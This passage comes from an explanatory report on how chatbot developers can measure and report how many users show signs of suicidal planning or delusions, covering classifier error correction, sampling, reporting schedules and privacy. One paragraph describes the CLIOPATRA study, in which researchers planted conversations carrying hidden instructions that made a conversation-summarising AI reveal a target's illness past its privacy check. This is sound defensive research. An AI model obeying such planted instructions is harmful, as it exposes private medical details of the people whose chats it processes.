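These tests differ in many ways, but the rarity of true cases explains much of the drop in the last column. If Verily's filter kept the same error rates in a population where 0.15% of users were in crisis, only about 16% of its flags would be right.

The Ash test also had only six cases with which to measure the classifier's sensitivity, so the 95% range is wide, from 54 to 100%. The range for specificity is 98.1 to 99.7%, which means the classifier wrongly flags between 0.3 and 1.9% of harmless conversations. For ChatGPT, even a false positive rate of 0.3% would be twice OpenAI's whole estimate of 0.15%.

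Classifiers also miss people whose writing differs from the test set. One Ash user made up a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. When the user later wrote only in the code, the app's separate safety classifier didn't trigger.

Delusions seem harder to detect than suicidal thoughts. In *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), an AI model found 80% of the user messages that human raters thought endorsed a delusion, but a third of its flags were wrong. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues ran an AI annotator over 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people, most of whom said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Two researchers read every message it flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged as suicidal but only 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. The team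 checked few of the unflagged messages, so nobody knows how many the annotator missed, and they recommend a "healthy uncertainty" about any proportion from an AI annotator.

Changing a classifier's instructions can greatly alter its accuracy, even with the same model. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* describes a test on 100 transcripts from a German crisis helpline for young people. For the lowest level of risk, plain instructions gave a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 49%, whereas instructions with examples gave 50% and 92%. A report that names the model but not its instructions therefore omits information readers need.

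### When clinicians disagree

A classifier can be tested only against someone's judgment, and clinicians don't always agree. In OpenAI's post, clinicians agreed 71 to 77% of the time on whether the chatbot's replies were desirable. That figure is relevant to the response failure rate, but it isn't evidence of how well clinicians recognise a suicidal user.

Some of that agreement is luck. If two clinicians each rejected a random half of the replies, they would agree 50% of the time. If each rejected a random 20%, they would agree 68% of the time, mostly because both would accept the reply. Statisticians adjust for this with a measure called *kappa*, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect:

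kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

At 74% observed agreement, kappa is 0.48 in the first case and 0.19 in the second. OpenAI didn't publish how many replies each clinician rejected, so readers can't tell which value is closer to the actual kappa.

If two clinicians agree on 74% of replies, they judge 26 of every 100 differently. If the stricter one rejected all 26, that clinician's failure rate would be 26 percentage points higher than the other's. Disagreements on real panels are probably less one-sided, but replacing a few lenient reviewers with strict ones could still change a published rate by several points. Meta had a similar problem when new training for its reviewers apparently raised its figure for nudity on Instagram by about half.

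Clinicians seem to agree more about suicide than about delusions. In the Ash audit, two reviewers reached the same conclusion about suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 332 of 343 conversations. Three psychiatrists who applied the four-level scale to 20 Reddit posts, which Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge is a small sample, never differed by more than one level. *The Dynamics of Delusion* reports a kappa of only 0.53 between human raters for user messages that might endorse a delusion. Figures for suicidal planning are therefore likely to be more stable than figures for psychosis.

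A developer can reduce the effect of disagreement between clinicians by having three of them label each case and taking the majority view. It can also give every new reviewer the same set of old cases, which would show whether the panel has become stricter. A percentage of agreement is easier to interpret when reported with kappa, or at least with how often the clinicians said yes.

### Correcting the count

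If a developer knows its classifier's sensitivity and specificity, it can work back from the flagged share to the true one. The flagged share has two parts, the true cases that the classifier catches and the non-cases that it flags by mistake:

flagged share = sensitivity × true prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true prevalence)

Solving this for the true prevalence gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, and that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to AI classifiers:

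true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the invented error rates, the corrected rate is (0.0022 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.999 − 1), or 0.0012 / 0.799, which is 0.15%. The correction removes the false alarms and adds back the cases the classifier missed.

The formula works only if the error rates are accurate, and for a rare signal the specificity must be accurate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. Suppose clinicians check 10,000 users who don't show the signal and find that the classifier wrongly flagged ten. The estimated specificity is 99.9%, but from sampling error alone the true value could be anywhere from about 99.82% to 99.95%. If the classifier flags 0.22% of users, the corrected prevalence could then be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.21%, which is 500,000 to 2.1 million people out of a billion users.

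A range that reflects only the number of users sampled would leave out the uncertainty in the classifier's error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty, and a way to narrow the interval by dividing the labelling between the two error rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction for these errors becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. For a rare signal, the correction can be unreliable even when the sum is much higher, because it subtracts a tiny false alarm rate from a tiny observed rate. If the true specificity were 99.78%, false alarms alone would account for the whole observed rate of 0.22%, and the corrected prevalence would be zero.

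OpenAI didn't make clear whether its 0.15% was corrected for classification errors, though it could do so in two sentences. If 0.15% was the raw flagged share and the invented error rates applied, the true figure would be 0.06%, or about 500,000 of 800 million weekly users instead of 1.2 million. With a specificity of 99.99%, it would be 0.175%, or 1.4 million.

Pinterest normally monitors uncorrected figures to keep its system simple. According to Dobi and colleagues, it turns the correction on once the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of measured prevalence. In the invented example, the false positive rate is nearly half of measured prevalence, so a chatbot developer would need the correction from the start.

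### How many users to check

Suppose a developer skips the classifier and has clinicians label a simple random sample of users. To estimate a prevalence *p* to within a tenth of its value, at 95% confidence, it needs this many:

n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (0.1² × p)

For a prevalence of 0.15%, the required sample is about 256,000 users, of whom roughly 384 would show the signal. For OpenAI's figure of 0.07% for psychosis or mania, it is about 550,000 users. A separate estimate for teenagers would need its own full sample of teenagers.

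Comparing two reports takes even more users than measuring a single rate. If each figure has a margin of error of 10%, the difference between them has a margin of about 14%, so an apparent fall from 0.15% to 0.13% could be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real change of 10%, a developer would need about a million randomly chosen users for each report.

*Stratified sampling* reduces this work. The developer divides users into groups, samples some groups more heavily, and then weights the results so that each group counts in proportion to its real size. With the invented error rates, clinicians could label about 3,400 flagged users and 54,000 unflagged ones and get the same precision as from 256,000 users chosen at random. At two minutes per user, this would cut the work from about 8,500 hours to 1,900. Two minutes is optimistic for someone who wrote 200 messages that week. *AI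 Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a study of simulated crises, limited each conversation to 20 turns or 4,000 words to keep clinicians' rating time even.

Most of the labels go to unflagged users, because the classifier leaves 300 true cases per million among them. Checking only flagged users would be much cheaper, but it shows only how many flags are correct. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), from a Microsoft team, used this approach on real conversations and acknowledges that it therefore couldn't estimate prevalence or the number of cases its system had missed. This is a reason to be wary of a report that says only that clinicians "reviewed flagged conversations."

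Pinterest goes further than two groups and gives every item its own chance of selection, based on its views and a risk score. For the same number of labels, this finds 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone. In simulations by Dobi and colleagues, moderate use of the risk score narrowed the range by about 46%, but relying on it too heavily made the range nearly three times as wide as moderate use did. This happens because the system then rarely picks low-risk items, so a single violation among them gets a very large weight.

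AI models can do much of the labelling. Pinterest's AI labels cost about 95% less than human ones, and its system can typically detect a week-to-week change of 5 to 6.5%. But AI models make errors too, so people still have to check a random sample of their labels.

Measuring the response failure rate takes a smaller sample. To measure a rate of 5% to within one percentage point, clinicians would need about 1,800 users who really showed the signal. Flagged users are easy to find, but a sample drawn only from them can understate the failure rate. Suppose the chatbot uses the same classifier to decide when to be careful, and responds badly to 5% of the flagged users in danger and 30% of those the classifier missed. If the classifier's sensitivity is 80%, the real failure rate is 10%, twice what a sample of flagged users would show. The Ash team avoided part of this problem by looking for people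 its safety classifier had missed. Clinicians confirmed 80 such conversations among 20,000, and in 77 of them the chatbot had given crisis resources anyway.

### Two reports about the same users

Suppose the developer replaces its classifier and publishes again six months later. Its users haven't changed, and 0.15% of them still show signs of suicidal planning. The table shows two possible new classifiers, with invented error rates and counts per million users.

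| | First report | Second report, with a more sensitive classifier | Second report, with a less specific classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Specificity | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Users who show the signal | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Correctly flagged | 1,200 | 1,350 | 1,200 |
| Wrongly flagged | about 1,000 | about 1,000 | about 2,000 |
| Flagged share | 0.220% | 0.235% | 0.320% |
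| Change from first report | | +7% | +45% |
| Prevalence after correction | 0.15% | 0.15% | 0.15% |

Halving the number of missed cases raises the flagged share by 7%, but lowering specificity by a tenth of a percentage point raises it by 45%. With a billion users, that drop in specificity would add a million people to the count.

Correcting with old error rates makes this worse. If the developer used the less specific classifier but still assumed 99.9% specificity, the formula would give 0.275%, an increase of 83%. Developers therefore need to remeasure the error rates whenever the classifier changes. They should also remeasure them periodically, because users' language changes and suppliers update their AI models.

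When a signal is rare, labelling errors tend to push the measured figure up, because false alarms add more to it than missed cases subtract. Pinterest therefore treats a sudden rise as suspect. Its staff rerun the labelling on the same items and have experts check the ones that affect the estimate most before accepting the rise as real. A chatbot developer should do the same, and should check a sudden fall just as carefully, because a fall is more tempting to publish unchecked.

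### Restating earlier figures

A developer can separate a change of method from a change in users by running both the old and new classifiers on data from both periods. This would help if, for example, the share of users with signs of suicidal planning actually rose by a tenth, from 0.15% to 0.165%, just as the developer switched to a less specific classifier.

| Flagged share | First period | Second period |
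|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 0.220% | 0.232% |
| New classifier | 0.320% | 0.332% |

A developer that published only the old figure for the first period and the new one for the second would show a rise from 0.220% to 0.332%, an increase of 51%. Both rows of the table show a rise of only 0.012 percentage points, so the remaining 0.1 points of the apparent increase come from the new classifier. After correction, the figures are 0.15% and 0.165%, which matches the real increase of 10%. The new row is a *restatement* that lets readers continue the series with the new method.

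In the Ash audit, the AI judge flagged 576 of 10,000 conversations in September 2025 and 224 of another 10,000 in December, an apparent fall of 61%. Most of the fall came from a change in the counting rule. In September a conversation counted if the judge flagged it in at least one of four runs, but in December the judge had to flag it in at least three. Stamatis and colleagues report that 318 of the 576 September conversations had only one or two flags. Without those, the September figure is 258 and the fall is 13%, which could be chance. Readers can make this correction only because the researchers published a breakdown of conversations by number of flags.

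If a definition changes, the old and new figures measure different things, so correcting for error isn't enough. For instance, if a developer starts counting implicit signs of suicidal planning as well as explicit ones, clinicians have to label the same sample under both definitions. Pinterest keeps numbered versions of its policies and instructions, and occasionally relabels older samples to keep its figures comparable.

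A company that keeps changing its methods can still produce a series worth reading if it publishes figures from both the old and new methods at each change. Drug companies already do this when they change how they estimate exposure, and running two classifiers on one sample costs much less than building the second one. If a company published only the newest figure each time, readers could not compare one report with the next, and OpenAI's warning about comparability gives little reason to expect it to publish more.

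A developer restating old figures can't run the new classifier on conversations that users have deleted or that it no longer keeps. If people in distress delete more of their chats than others do, the restated figures will be too low. It is safer to run the old and new classifiers side by side for at least one full period before retiring the old one. Each change of classifier still adds some uncertainty to the comparison, so after five changes in two years the first and last figures might be only loosely comparable. It is better to save up small improvements and make them all at once.

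Readers can check whether each figure has a version number for its method, and whether the first report after a method change gives results under both the old and new methods. If it gives only the new result, they should treat that result as the start of a new series, even if the press release describes a trend.

### Reading private conversations to count them

People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and may not expect a stranger to read those conversations to produce a statistic. OpenAI's classifiers already scan conversations for signs of distress, so the extra intrusion comes mainly from clinicians reading the sampled conversations to label them. If the sample were 58,000 users out of a billion, clinicians would read the conversations of about one user in 17,000.

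*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system Anthropic can use to study conversations. An AI model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries and discards small groups, and other models describe each group and check the description for private information. Staff see the descriptions and percentages instead of the chats.

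In spring 2026, three outside research groups used this system, now called Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) reports that results depended on how researchers worded their questions, and that errors are hard to catch because no one can read the underlying conversations. The researchers first tested their questions on a public set of chats, but some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations. Not being able to read the conversations is a serious weakness for measuring a rare signal, because a developer can't measure its classifier's specificity unless someone reads real conversations, and it needs the specificity to correct the count.

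The privacy protection isn't complete either. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of the system, using invented medical chats as targets. They planted conversations that resembled a target's and contained hidden instructions to reveal the target's illness in the published description. Knowing only the target's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the medical history in up to 65% of cases, and the automated privacy check didn't reliably catch the leaks. Imperial College London, which Anthropic commissioned to audit the privacy of its pilot, couldn't identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues respond that the audit didn't consider an attacker who plants conversations.

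Their attack works through written descriptions, so it matters less for a harm report, which can consist entirely of numbers. The developer can also give those numbers a formal guarantee called *differential privacy* by adding a small random amount to each count, so that the published result would be almost equally likely whether or not any one person's data were included. *Urania* (2025) applies this method to summaries of chatbot use. For a simple count of users, a common setting changes the result by no more than three people 95% of the time. A change that small doesn't matter in a count of 1.5 million, but it could badly distort a count of eight Danish teenagers, which the developer probably shouldn't publish anyway. Differential privacy protects people from readers of the report, but it doesn't stop a clinician from seeing their messages.

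Another approach is to analyse only the chatbot's replies. Akpinar and colleagues do this partly to limit the handling of sensitive user data, although replies can also reveal a lot about the user. They look for eight kinds of reply, such as those in which the chatbot claims to have feelings or presents itself as better than human friends. Averaged over the eight kinds, their best system found 76% of the cases in human-labelled test replies, and 86% of its flags were correct. This could help measure some bad replies, but it can't show how many users are in danger.

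Developers could ask permission instead, but people in distress may be less willing to give it. If 40% of ordinary users agreed but only 20% of those with suicidal plans did, a true prevalence of 0.15% would appear to be 0.075%. Volunteers are more useful for testing a classifier than for estimating prevalence, provided the classifier's error rates are the same for them as for other users.

None of these methods removes the need for people to read some conversations. Forbidding this altogether would be unreasonable, because nobody could then correct the published number. But a developer should tell users that it happens and remove names before clinicians see anything. It should not use the labels for advertising or account penalties, or share them with the police. Pinterest's labels trigger no action against anyone, which is a good rule for statistics but an uncomfortable one when a clinician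 reads that somebody plans to die tonight. The developer has to decide before taking the first sample whether clinicians can alert a crisis team, because they can't send help to a user nobody can identify.

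## Setting the timetable and the contents of each report

A developer or regulator setting up regular reports has to choose an interval, a data lock point (the cutoff date for the data included) and a publication deadline. They also have to decide which events call for an extra report and when reports may become less frequent. American state laws on referral counts leave several of these choices open, and their yearly figures will already be old when readers see them.

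### How old the figures are under state law

If a chatbot refers a user to a crisis line on 1 January 2027, Oregon's deadline allows the referral to go unreported until 31 December 2028, almost two years later. In California, operators would report it to the state after 18 months if they file each July, and the public might see it later still.

Washington sets no fixed date for operators to publish their count of referrals. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) treats the count as a website disclosure, not a formal report. A referral made on 1 January 2027 would appear in the count after a year if the operator updated its website on 1 January 2028, but after nearly two years if it waited until that December.

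Other reporting systems are much faster.

| Report | Age of the oldest event on publication or filing | Age of the newest event |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon referral count, posted on the last permitted day | 24 months | 12 months |
| California referral count, filed on 1 July | 18 months | 6 months |
| European report on a new medicine | 8 months | 70 days |
| Meta's report on July to September 2025 | 5 months | 10 weeks |
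| American report on a new drug | 4 months | 30 days |

Oregon's reports may also mix two periods. Operators must describe their crisis protocol alongside the count, but the law doesn't specify which period the description must cover. A report from December 2028 could describe that month's protocol next to a count of 2027 referrals made under an older one. Operators can avoid this by describing the protocol they used during the year the count covers and listing any later changes.

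Chatbots change a lot in such a gap. OpenAI released ten numbered versions of its GPT models, from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2, between August 2025 and November 2026. That is just over 15 months, less than California's gap. Counting GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1, OpenAI released at least 12 versions within Oregon's two years.

Some of those versions never became the model most people use, so a fairer count includes only changes to the default model for free users. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, and GPT-5.5 Instant replaced it as the default in May, as Chowdhry reports in *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Instant As New Default Model*. GPT-5.6 Luna followed in August and GPT-6 Luna in October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). At that pace of about one new default every ten weeks, OpenAI would change the default about seven times in California's gap and ten times in Oregon's.

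### Quarterly, half-yearly or yearly

A long reporting interval can hide a bad model. Suppose a new default model gives bad replies to 20% of suicidal users, compared with 7% for the models before and after it, and the developer replaces it after seven weeks, as OpenAI did with its August 2025 default. The table shows what readers would see in the report for that period. It also assumes that clinicians need 1,900 hours to measure the prevalence of one signal to within a tenth of its value, and that the developer publishes 60 days after the data lock point.

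| | Quarterly | Half-yearly | Yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported failure rate | 14% | 10.5% | 8.75% |
| Age of the oldest data on publication | 5 months | 8 months | 14 months |
| Clinicians' hours per year, for equally precise reports | 7,600 | 3,800 | 1,900 |
| Margin of error in each report, with only 1,900 hours a year | 20% | 14% | 10% |
| Data needed for a comparison with the same period a year earlier | 15 months | 18 months | 24 months |

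The quarterly figure is double the normal rate, while the yearly one could pass for a small deterioration.

The best argument against quarterly reports is noise. If a developer spreads the same number of labels over four reports instead of one, each estimate has twice the margin of error. More reports also make it more likely that random variation will produce a headline. Three years of quarterly reports allow 11 comparisons between successive quarters. If nothing changed in that time and each comparison had a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 40%.

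But readers can average four noisy quarterly figures into a reliable yearly one. If a report gives only the yearly figure, they can't recover the quarterly ones. A large developer can also pay for more labels, since 7,600 hours at $150 an hour would cost a little over $1 million a year for each signal.

If reports come out more than once a year, seasonal changes in who uses a chatbot can distort comparisons between them. Suppose 10 million teenagers use a chatbot each week in term time but only 6 million do in July, because those who only want help with homework stay away. If 20,000 show signs of distress in both periods, the share rises from 0.20% to 0.33% even though the number hasn't changed. Reports should therefore compare each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, as well as with the previous quarter.

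On balance, large developers should publish a short table every quarter and a fuller report once a year. Publishing every six months with separate figures for each quarter, as Meta now does, is an acceptable second choice. It would match the timing of the moderation reports OpenAI must publish under the Digital Services Act.

Small operators need a longer interval between reports. If 0.15% of a companion app's 100,000 weekly users showed signs of suicidal planning, that would be 150 people. Chance alone could move the number by about 16% in either direction, even if clinicians read every conversation. A yearly report is enough for such an app, unless its figures suggest an unusual problem.

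The best data lock points are the ends of calendar quarters. All three states count referrals by calendar year, so an operator could add up four quarters to get its state figure. Using the same quarters would also mean that different companies' reports cover the same months. Sixty days is long enough to prepare the report if clinicians label a sample every week. Weekly sampling also prevents a company from tightening its safeguards only for the week it plans to measure.

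### ChatGPT for Teens on the European drug calendar

OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. If European drug rules applied and the reporting schedule started that day, these would be the first reports.

| Report | Period covered | Data lock point | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 18 February 2027 | 29 April 2027 |
| 2 | 6 months | 18 August 2027 | 27 October 2027 |
| 3 | 6 months | 18 February 2028 | 28 April 2028 |
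| 4 | 6 months | 18 August 2028 | 27 October 2028 |
| 5 | 12 months | 18 August 2029 | 27 October 2029 |
| 6 | 12 months | 18 August 2030 | 27 October 2030 |

The next report would cover three years and come out in November 2033. Some of the teenagers in it would be 20 by then.

The first report would come too late to help parents decide whether to trust the new protections at launch. The Youth AI Safety Institute published its before-and-after tests 50 days after the launch, nearly seven months before OpenAI's report would be due. If reports covered calendar quarters and were due 60 days after each quarter ended, OpenAI would have published its first figures by 29 November 2026. Those figures would have covered only six weeks, but parents would have had them five months earlier.

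The launch date is also a less natural starting point than it is for a drug. MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026) reported that OpenAI didn't expect full availability in Australia until 8 September. Other changes came just before the launch. On 6 August, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a new default model for free users that week and unlimited text chats from the following week. GPT-6 reached free users on 8 October. A single figure for the six months to February couldn't separate the effects of the teen settings, the two models and the unlimited chats.

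OpenAI also retires models too quickly for this schedule. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), it retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026, about six months after release, and GPT-5.1 in March, about four months after release. GPT-5.2 lasted six months. GPT-5.5 lasted slightly less; OpenAI withdrew it on 14 October, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). If the European deadline had been counted from each model's release, all four would have been gone from ChatGPT before their first reports were due.

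Copying the drug rules exactly would even excuse developers from most of those reports. According to the European Medicines Agency, a drug company that gives up its approval before a report is due normally doesn't have to file that report. Under a similar rule, a chatbot developer could avoid publishing a model's failure rate by retiring the model a week before the report is due. Developers should have to report on every model that people used during the reporting period, including those they have since withdrawn.

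The European calendar suits chatbots least after the second year, when reports become less frequent. Doctors usually understand a drug better after two years on the market, but by August 2028 ChatGPT for Teens may be running on a model that nobody outside OpenAI has seen yet. If default models keep changing at the 2026 pace, each yearly report would cover about five of them and the three-year report about 15.

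### Events that call for an extra report

Even quarterly figures can be five months old, so some events need a faster report. OpenAI's own history provides examples of four kinds.

| Event | Example | Who should decide that it has occurred |
|---|---|---|
| New default model | GPT-6 for free users, October 2026 | No one, because a written rule applies on the release date |
| New user group or much wider access | ChatGPT for Teens and unlimited free chats, August 2026 | No one, for the same reason |
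| Changed safeguard | New handling of distressed users, October 2025 | The developer's safety staff, under published criteria, with a regulator able to overrule them |
| Sudden rise in a signal or in bad replies | Withdrawal of an o4-mini update, June 2025 | An automatic threshold that the developer publishes in advance |

OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected more "content flags". Its release note didn't specify what the system had flagged or how often. A developer that can notice a problem and act on it this quickly could publish the numbers behind its decision within a month.

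The extra report for a change of model or safeguard could be very short, giving the response failure rate for the two weeks before the change and the two weeks after. If clinicians spent two minutes on each of about 1,800 users per period, the comparison would take them about 120 hours, plus time to look for people the classifier missed. Changes to the default model alone would require about five of these reports a year.

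Deciding which smaller updates count is harder. According to Releasebot, OpenAI changed the GPT-6 model for free users on 29 October 2026 to make it more concise and less flattering. How readily a chatbot agrees may matter a great deal to someone with delusions, but a company could describe this update as a change of style. To settle doubtful cases, a developer could run the same crisis conversations before and after every update and publish an extra report if the failure rate changes by more than, say, two percentage points.

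Developers also make changes by accident. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI unintentionally reduced how long GPT-5.2 reasoned at one of its settings, then restored the old level on 4 February. Nothing indicates that this harmed anyone, but a rule that applied only to announced changes would have missed it. So a schedule also needs a threshold based on the signals themselves.

A badly chosen threshold can miss a large rise. Suppose a developer must publish when the weekly share of flagged users is 20% above the average of the previous eight weeks. If the share grows by 3% every week, it will always be about 14% above that average and never trigger a report, even though it more than quadruples in a year. The threshold should also compare each week with the last published report. Something other than the chatbot, such as a celebrity's suicide, could cause a rise. Developers should first check for a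 labelling error and then publish the rise with whatever explanation they have.

A regulator should also be able to demand a report when no trigger has occurred. European drug regulators can do this at any time. If they set no deadline, the company has 90 days from the cutoff date for the report's data, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2013). None of the three state referral laws gives an agency this power.

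### When reports may become rarer

A regulator could let a developer move from quarterly to half-yearly reports after two years in which it has met every deadline, restated its figures when methods changed, and had no unexplained rise in bad replies. Quarterly reports should resume when the developer opens the chatbot to a new group, such as younger children. The chatbot's age is a poor reason to report less often, because even an old chatbot may run on a model that is only weeks old.

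The company shouldn't set its reporting schedule alone, because it will most want to skip a report when the figures are bad. European drug companies can ask for a different frequency on only three grounds: public health, avoiding duplicate assessments, and international consistency. The European Medicines Agency can still require one more six-monthly report after it moves a medicine to yearly reports. Changes to a medicine's schedule take six months to take effect. The same delay for chatbots would make it hard for a developer to change the schedule to hide a quarter it already knew was bad.

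### What each report should contain

Readers can compare reports only if each one contains the same things. The table lists seven, with a sign that something has gone wrong.

| Contents | What to publish | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The same measures as last time | Prevalence, response failure rates, referrals and user totals, in the same order | A measure disappears or moves to an appendix |
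| Definitions | The full text, with examples and a version number | The wording changes but the version number doesn't |
| Uncertainty | A range for each estimate, the sample size and the classifier's error rates | A figure such as 0.15% appears without a range |
| Changes of method | The date, the reason, and results under both methods | A figure jumps in the quarter a new classifier starts |
| Restated history | Every earlier period, including bad ones | A chart begins at the worst quarter |
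| Actions taken | Dates of new models and safeguards, and whether they worked | The next report doesn't mention a promised fix |
| Omissions | What is missing, why, and when it will appear | The company gives the same excuse several times |

To list models accurately, developers should record which model wrote each reply, because ChatGPT can switch models in the middle of a conversation. In October 2025, OpenAI was sending sensitive parts of some conversations to a different model from the one the user had chosen. If a report assigned each conversation to the chosen model, it could attribute good or bad replies to the wrong one.

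European drug reports have one section on actions the company took for safety reasons and another on whether its measures to reduce risk worked. Chatbot developers may soon have a legal reason to keep similar records. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes rules that Colorado's attorney general proposed in August. To judge whether a company took reasonable measures to protect minors, the attorney general would consider how well the company tested and monitored its safeguards, fixed problems and documented the work.

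Some omissions are reasonable. A developer may withhold a very small count to protect people's privacy, or delay a figure after finding a fault in its classifier. European drug rules likewise list only "unjustified" omissions as failures. A developer that withholds the failure rate for teenage users because its method is "under review" should give the review's end date and publish the figure then.

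### A fixed schedule or reports only when there is news

Developers could instead publish only when they have important findings. They would save the cost of routine reports, and readers would not have to wait until the end of a quarter. Routine reports can also make important findings easy to miss, because they appear among pages that hardly change from one report to the next.

OpenAI already publishes some safety results this way, in the system cards it releases with new models to describe their tests and risks. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced that these cards now include tests of how models respond to users under 18 on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders. This timing gives readers the results when they most need them. But system cards report mainly on difficult test conversations, and they come out too early to include figures on how the model has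 responded to real users.

The main weakness of publishing only when there is news is that the company decides what counts as news. At launch, OpenAI promised to keep publishing what it learns about teenagers but gave no dates, so nobody can say it is late.

Readers also need regular reports to interpret extra ones. If a developer announced that 6% of its replies to suicidal users had failed after an update, readers would need figures from earlier quarters to tell whether that was unusual. Regular reports provide those figures. In a quarter without news, the report can be a single page with the same table and the words "no significant change".

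A fixed schedule lets a company delay the first figures on a risky model by releasing it just after a data lock point. If the company released the model on 1 January, the first regular figures would not be due until 30 May. An extra report on the model's first two weeks, with a 30-day deadline, would be due by mid-February.

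## Checking the reports and keeping companies candid

A company can meet every deadline and still choose methods that make it look good. It has a strong reason to, because the developer that looks hardest for users in danger will find the most. Suppose two chatbots each have 100 million weekly users, 150,000 of whom show signs of suicidal planning. One developer's classifier finds 90% of these people and the other's finds 30%. If both publish the number they found, the careful company reports 135,000 people and the careless one 45,000. Many readers will conclude that the careful company's chatbot is three times as dangerous.

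### What publishing cost OpenAI

Stories about chatbot deaths soon began to cite OpenAI's October 2025 estimates regularly. Within days, the television station WKBW quoted them in a report on bereaved families and lawmakers, and the newspaper Dawn reported them alongside the Raine family's lawsuit and the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry. A month later, Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis* put the number of users with signs of "serious mental health emergencies" at roughly three million. That is the highest total the figures allow, and it counts emotional attachment as an emergency. In August 2026, Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* still used the 0.15% figure, rescaled to 1.35 million people a week.

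Most of this coverage was fair, but journalists had no such number for OpenAI's competitors. In a deposition, Elon Musk linked ChatGPT to suicides and claimed that his own chatbot, Grok, had a safer record, according to the OECD's *Elon Musk Accuses OpenAI's ChatGPT of Causing User Harm Amid Legal Disputes* (2026). Checking that claim would require comparable figures for Grok, which its developer doesn't seem to have published.

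Seven families sued OpenAI in the month after the post, according to the Pulitzer Center, but there is no evidence that the figures prompted the lawsuits. It is unclear whether any plaintiff has relied on the October percentages in court. The percentages would be weak evidence because they don't show what happened to any one person. Internal records are far more useful to a plaintiff. The Raine family's complaint alleges that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The family's lawyers could not have cited those flags if OpenAI had never built the monitoring system.

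Lawsuits may therefore discourage measuring even more than publishing, because plaintiffs can demand any internal figures that exist, published or not. Not measuring is also a legal risk, since a plaintiff can argue that the company should have looked. Companies still put off looking. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint from the New York Times, describes a period when OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law required, child exploitation material, but did not yet search conversations for self-harm or distress. As a result, the company didn't see how common disturbing conversations were.

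### How hospitals responded to published death rates

Surgeons faced a similar problem in the early 1990s. New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990. In 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons, and Pennsylvania began publishing both. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but doctors know things about a patient that databases don't record, so surgeons could still improve their published rate by declining the riskiest cases.

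Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested whether this happened. They used hospital insurance records from 1987 to 1994 for elderly Americans who had bypass surgery or a heart attack, including about 1.77 million heart attack cases, and compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states. Hospitals can choose whom to offer a bypass, but they can hardly turn away someone having a heart attack. If bypass patients became a healthier group and heart attack patients did not, hospitals were probably choosing healthier patients for surgery.

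| Outcome | Change linked to the report cards |
|---|---|
| Illness of bypass patients before surgery | 3.7 to 5.3% lower |
| Illness of heart attack patients before admission | No fall |
| Chance of a bypass within a year of a heart attack | Up 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points from 13.1%, all among healthier patients |
| Sicker patients readmitted with heart failure | Up about 2.3 points from 9.4% |
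| Sicker patients readmitted with another heart attack | Up about 0.5 points from 5.5% |
| Sicker patients who died within a year | Up 0.8 points in one version of the analysis, no clear change in the other |

The report cards also did some good. More of the sickest heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better equipped to treat them, and healthier patients had slightly fewer readmissions for heart failure. But Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards left patients worse off on balance, at least in the short run. They also cite a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons admitted that the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

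Several other studies of New York found dramatic improvements in care. Badly rated hospitals changed how they treated patients, and highly rated ones gained market share. Dranove and colleagues object that those studies counted only people who had surgery. Suppose a hospital operates on 100 patients who need a bypass. Surgery kills 1% of the 80 healthier ones and 10% of the 20 sicker ones, so expected deaths are 2.8 and the published death rate is 2.8%. If the hospital instead turns away ten of the sicker patients, its published rate falls to 2%. But if 20% of those ten die without surgery, expected deaths among all 100 rise to 3.8.

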